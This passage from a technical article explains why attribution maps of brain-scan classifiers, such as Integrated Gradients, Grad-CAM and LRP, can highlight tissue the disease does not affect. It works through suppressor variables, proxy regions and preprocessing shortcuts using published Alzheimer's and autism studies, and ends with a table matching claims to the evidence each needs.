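An IG map can stay the same across retrained networks, pass a deletion test and still highlight tissue that the disease does not affect. This can happen because a network learns to use whatever improves its predictions, and healthy tissue can improve them in several ways.

### Regions that cancel noise

A suppressor variable has no relation to the disease but improves the prediction by removing noise from another measurement. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two measurements:

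x₁ = disease + noise

x₂ = noise

The noise might be a heartbeat that disturbs both recordings. The best score is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the disease signal exactly. Its weights are +1 and −1, so x₂ counts as much as x₁, even though x₂ alone gives no information about who is ill.

The table applies this score to four people. The disease signal is 1 in patients and 0 in controls. In both groups, the noise is +2 or −2 equally often. The IG baseline is the average healthy person, for whom x₁ and x₂ are both 0.

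| Person | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | 3 | 2 | 1 | +3 | −2 |
| Patient B | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| Control C | 2 | 2 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Control D | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | +2 |

All four maps are correct, and the values in each add up to the score. The signed maps show x₂ as negative in A and C and positive in B and D. Magnitude maps show it as important in all four patients. Positive-only maps show it only in B and D. Patient B's positive-only map is the most misleading, because the diseased region disappears and only the healthy one remains.

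The next table averages the two patients' maps.

| Average over patients | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | +1 | 0 |
| Positive-only | 1.5 | 1 |
| Magnitude | 2 | 2 |

Only the signed average gives the healthy region an attribution of zero. In a linear model, a region's average attribution is its weight times the average difference between the patients and the baseline. If the baseline is the average of healthy people and the patients have the same average in that region, the attribution is zero whatever the weight. This is another reason to average maps before removing the signs.

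With a black baseline, x₂'s attribution would be negative in nearly everyone, because real intensities are above zero. The average attribution would be about equally negative in patients and controls, so the researcher would have to compare the groups to see that x₂ has no link to the disease. In a deep network, the gradient also varies between people, so the attributions may not cancel completely when averaged.

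A model can also use a diseased region to cancel noise. Suppose that x₂ = 0.2 × disease + noise. The best score is now 1.25 × (x₁ − x₂), and the average attribution of x₂ in patients is −0.25, even though the disease raises x₂. Something similar might explain why some multiple sclerosis lesions had negative values in the LRP maps described earlier.

#### How large the effect can be

A suppressor can have a larger weight than the region with the signal. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, one measurement correlates with the class at 0.83 and the other at 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the class at 0.92.

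*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested this on artificial 8 × 8 pixel images. The class signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class was in the upper left and upper right. Many attribution methods highlighted the upper right corner, which had no class signal. LRP and two methods based on shuffling pixel values gave that corner more importance than the lower left, which had the signal without the distractor.

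The simulation did not include IG, but *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. It is less clear how much suppressors matter in real brain scans. Wilming and colleagues say the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications.

A deletion test can't reveal the problem. Setting x₂ to 0 in the four people changes their scores to 3, −1, 2 and −2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model now classifies patient B as healthy and control C as ill, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. This drop would correctly show that the model depends on x₂.

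#### Whether the model "uses" a suppressor

Defenders of IG can reply that the model does use x₂, so the map is right to show it. Wilming and colleagues accept that a map of what influences a model can be useful for debugging. But *Explainable AI needs formalization* questions whether "use" is the right word, because the score in this kind of example is statistically independent of x₂, so people with high and low values of x₂ have the same distribution of scores.

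The disagreement is mostly about which inputs one imagines changing. If a researcher edits x₂ in the computer and leaves x₁ alone, the score changes, and IG describes this behaviour. In real people, the noise changes x₁ and x₂ together, and their effects on the score cancel. The reply therefore defends IG well as a description of the network, but it doesn't help a reader who takes the map as a list of diseased regions. A doctor could also reject a good model because its map highlights a region known to be healthy.

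Haufe and colleagues propose a check for linear models, which is to compute the covariance of each measurement with the model's output:

a = Σw

Here w contains the weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements, and, for a single output, a is the activation pattern up to a constant. For the four people above, the covariance with the score is 0.25 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses this covariance to interpret connections between brain areas.

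A researcher can do the same with a deep network by computing each voxel's covariance with the predicted score across people in the test set. However, the resulting map includes regions that vary with the score but the network ignores, so it can't replace the IG map. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that appear in a conventional attribution map and are also statistically related to the target.

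### Regions that stand in for one another

In Alzheimer's disease, the ventricles expand as the tissue around them shrinks, so they are not a suppressor. A network can use them as a stand-in for the hippocampus.

Suppose a network estimates the amount of shrinkage from two readings, one from the hippocampus and one from the ventricles, and each reading equals the true amount plus independent noise. The best weighted average weights each reading in inverse proportion to its noise variance. If that variance is 1.0 for the hippocampus and 0.25 for the more visible ventricles, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. On average, the ventricles get 80% of the attribution, although the disease affected both readings equally. The size of an attribution therefore depends partly on how clearly a structure shows up on the scan.

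If both readings are good, retraining can move the credit from one to the other. Suppose the true shrinkage has a variance of 1 and both readings have a noise variance of 0.05. Equal weights explain 97.5% of the variation in shrinkage, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8, in either order, still explain 96.6%. Most of the credit could therefore go to the hippocampus in one network and to the ventricles in another, with almost no difference in accuracy.

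*Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset* (2025) reports similar accuracy from the brain's outline, the ventricles or the hippocampi, so such an exchange could happen with real scans. The masks from retrained networks described earlier also suggest that networks can rely on partly different tissue. Neither result shows attribution shifting specifically between the hippocampus and the ventricles. To test for this, a researcher could add up the signed attributions in each structure for ten retrained networks. If the two totals vary a lot across networks but their sum hardly changes, the networks are probably exchanging one structure for the other, and any claim should be about both structures together.

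Because of this ambiguity, Siegel and colleagues had to remove shared variation from their targets so that only one region carried the signal. Real diagnoses are not corrected in this way. Which region the network uses as a stand-in can also matter for patients, since a network that relies on the ventricles may give a high Alzheimer's score to someone whose ventricles are large for another reason.

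### Shortcuts in the data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease. Preparing the scans can create one.

#### Skull-stripping and Alzheimer's disease

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) investigated which features of a T1-weighted scan an Alzheimer's classifier needs. They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 controls, all from ADNI, a large Alzheimer's imaging study.

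The researchers trained the same network architecture 30 times on each of eight versions of the scans. Four versions included the skull, and in the other four, software had removed everything except the brain. In each group of four, one version kept the original intensities and the other three were binarised in different ways, so that every voxel was either black or white.

| Version of the scans | Accuracy |
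| --- | --- |
| With skull, original intensities | 71.1% |
| Skull-stripped, original intensities | 81.6% |
| Skull-stripped and binarised | 78–82% |

Binarisation removes most of the contrast between grey and white matter but leaves shapes visible. Accuracy hardly fell, so the networks did not need that contrast to classify the skull-stripped scans. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping introduces a shortcut, because it turns the brain's contour into a sharp edge that the networks can use.

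The accuracies are good evidence that shape was enough, but they don't show that the shape was an artefact. A shrunken brain has a different outline from a healthy one, and removing the skull may make that outline easier to see. The maps can't distinguish between these explanations either. They are LRP maps with β = 0, which leave out negative contributions, and even a perfect map of the contour would look the same whether the cue came from shrinkage or from the skull-stripping software.

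Tests on other data partly support the shortcut explanation. The performance of two of the models trained on stripped and binarised scans fell to near chance on local scans from Austria. This would happen if the models had learned something peculiar to ADNI, but it could also happen because binarisation can produce different shapes when a new scanner changes the intensities. A more specific test would be to strip the same scans with two different programs and compare the models' scores. The brain is the same in both versions, so any change in score must come from the processing.

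Two other studies had similar findings. *Interpretable Brain Disease Classification and Relevance-Guided Deep Learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2021) used scans from 128 people with Alzheimer's disease and 290 controls, and reports that features outside the brain tissue were crucial to the classifier. Using the maps during training to guide the network toward brain tissue reduced this reliance and raised accuracy. *An unexpected confounder* (Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika, 2024) reports that networks use brain shape when they classify scans from different databases.

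#### The rim in an autism study

In *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models*, Chen (2025) trained a network on T1-weighted scans of 539 people with autism and 573 controls from 17 sites. A support vector machine then made the final classification from the network's features. Accuracy was 76% and the AUROC was 0.80 on sites not used in training.

Chen averaged Grad-CAM maps within each group and subtracted the control average from the autism average. The strongest positive differences formed a rim along the outer edge of the cortex. Chen notes that skull-stripping, alignment or resampling may have contributed to this pattern, and calls it "model-behavior evidence, not a definitive neuroanatomical finding".

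That caution is justified. Testing on unseen sites protects against shortcuts tied to a particular scanner, but not against shortcuts that work at every site. For example, if people with autism moved more during the scan at every site, the network could use the resulting blur at the brain's edge to classify scans from a new site too. In addition, the maps describe the network's temporary classification layer, but the reported accuracy came from a support vector machine.

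Chen interprets the blue areas near the centre of the brain as evidence for the control class. But in a difference between group averages, blue means only that the values were larger in the control group's maps. Whether those values favour "control" depends on which class score the researcher used for each map.

#### Comparing the map with a map of the suspected shortcut

If researchers suspect a particular shortcut, they can train a second network to predict it and compare the two networks' maps. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, did this with sex and Alzheimer's disease. They trained a classifier on 174 healthy women, 4 healthy men, 2 women with Alzheimer's disease and 140 men with it, so that sex predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly. They also trained a sex classifier and an Alzheimer's classifier on more balanced data.

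The researchers ranked 95 brain regions by their average Grad-CAM value for each network. After they controlled for the balanced classifier's ranking, the rankings from the biased classifier and the sex classifier correlated at 0.89. This is good evidence of a shortcut, though two networks can also respond to different features in the same region.

Achara and colleagues also tried to predict sex from the classifiers' internal features. This worked almost as well for the balanced network (AUROC 0.76) as for the biased one (0.79). A network can therefore contain information about sex without relying on it much for the diagnosis, so finding that information does not prove that the network uses a shortcut.

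### Which wording a map supports

A sentence about the disease needs more evidence than a sentence about one prediction. The table lists common wordings from weakest to strongest.

| Wording | Suitable map | Additional evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Compared with the average healthy brain, this region contributed +0.6 to the score" | Signed IG map in its original units | Completeness check |
| "The model's output rose because of this region" | Signed map, or a positive-only map to find candidates | The score falls when healthy values replace the region |
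| "The model used this region" | Signed or magnitude map | Replacement tests on many new people, with random rankings and untrained networks for comparison |
| "Models trained for this diagnosis use this region" | Maps from about ten retrained networks | Similar accuracy and consistent replacement results across the networks |
| "This region carries information about the disease" | No map is enough | The region predicts the diagnosis by itself, including at new sites and after accounting for age, sex, head size and scanner |
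| "The disease affects this region" | No map is enough | An independent sample, plus follow-up scans or tissue studies that show the disease changing the region |

A claim that the model gave a score "because of" a region needs the replacement test, since resetting one voxel can move the score opposite to the direction its attribution implies, as shown earlier. A positive-only map can help in choosing which regions to test, but it can't show a region's net contribution.

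A region that the model used may be a suppressor, a stand-in or a shortcut. Training a new network on that region alone helps to tell these apart. The network would perform at chance if the region were a pure suppressor such as x₂, but could still do well if it were a stand-in or a shortcut. Testing the network on scans from new sites and with different preprocessing can then expose many shortcuts. To find out whether the hippocampus adds information beyond the ventricles, the researcher can compare a network trained on both structures with one trained on the ventricles alone.

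Even a reliable link between a brain region and a diagnosis does not establish what caused what. The disease may have changed the region, an unusual region may have raised the risk of the disease, or a third factor may have influenced both. Scans from before and after the disease began are much better evidence of which happened than a more accurate attribution map.

Chen's paper makes a stronger claim in its abstract than in its results section. The results section says that the model relies mainly on global features and the cortical boundary, and that further checks are needed before anyone draws biological conclusions. The abstract presents midline frontal, temporal and parietal regions as key contributors, "broadly consistent with prior ASD neuroimaging findings". Agreement with earlier findings makes a biological explanation more plausible, but it doesn't rule out preprocessing as the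 source of the pattern, so the maps support only the claim in the results section.
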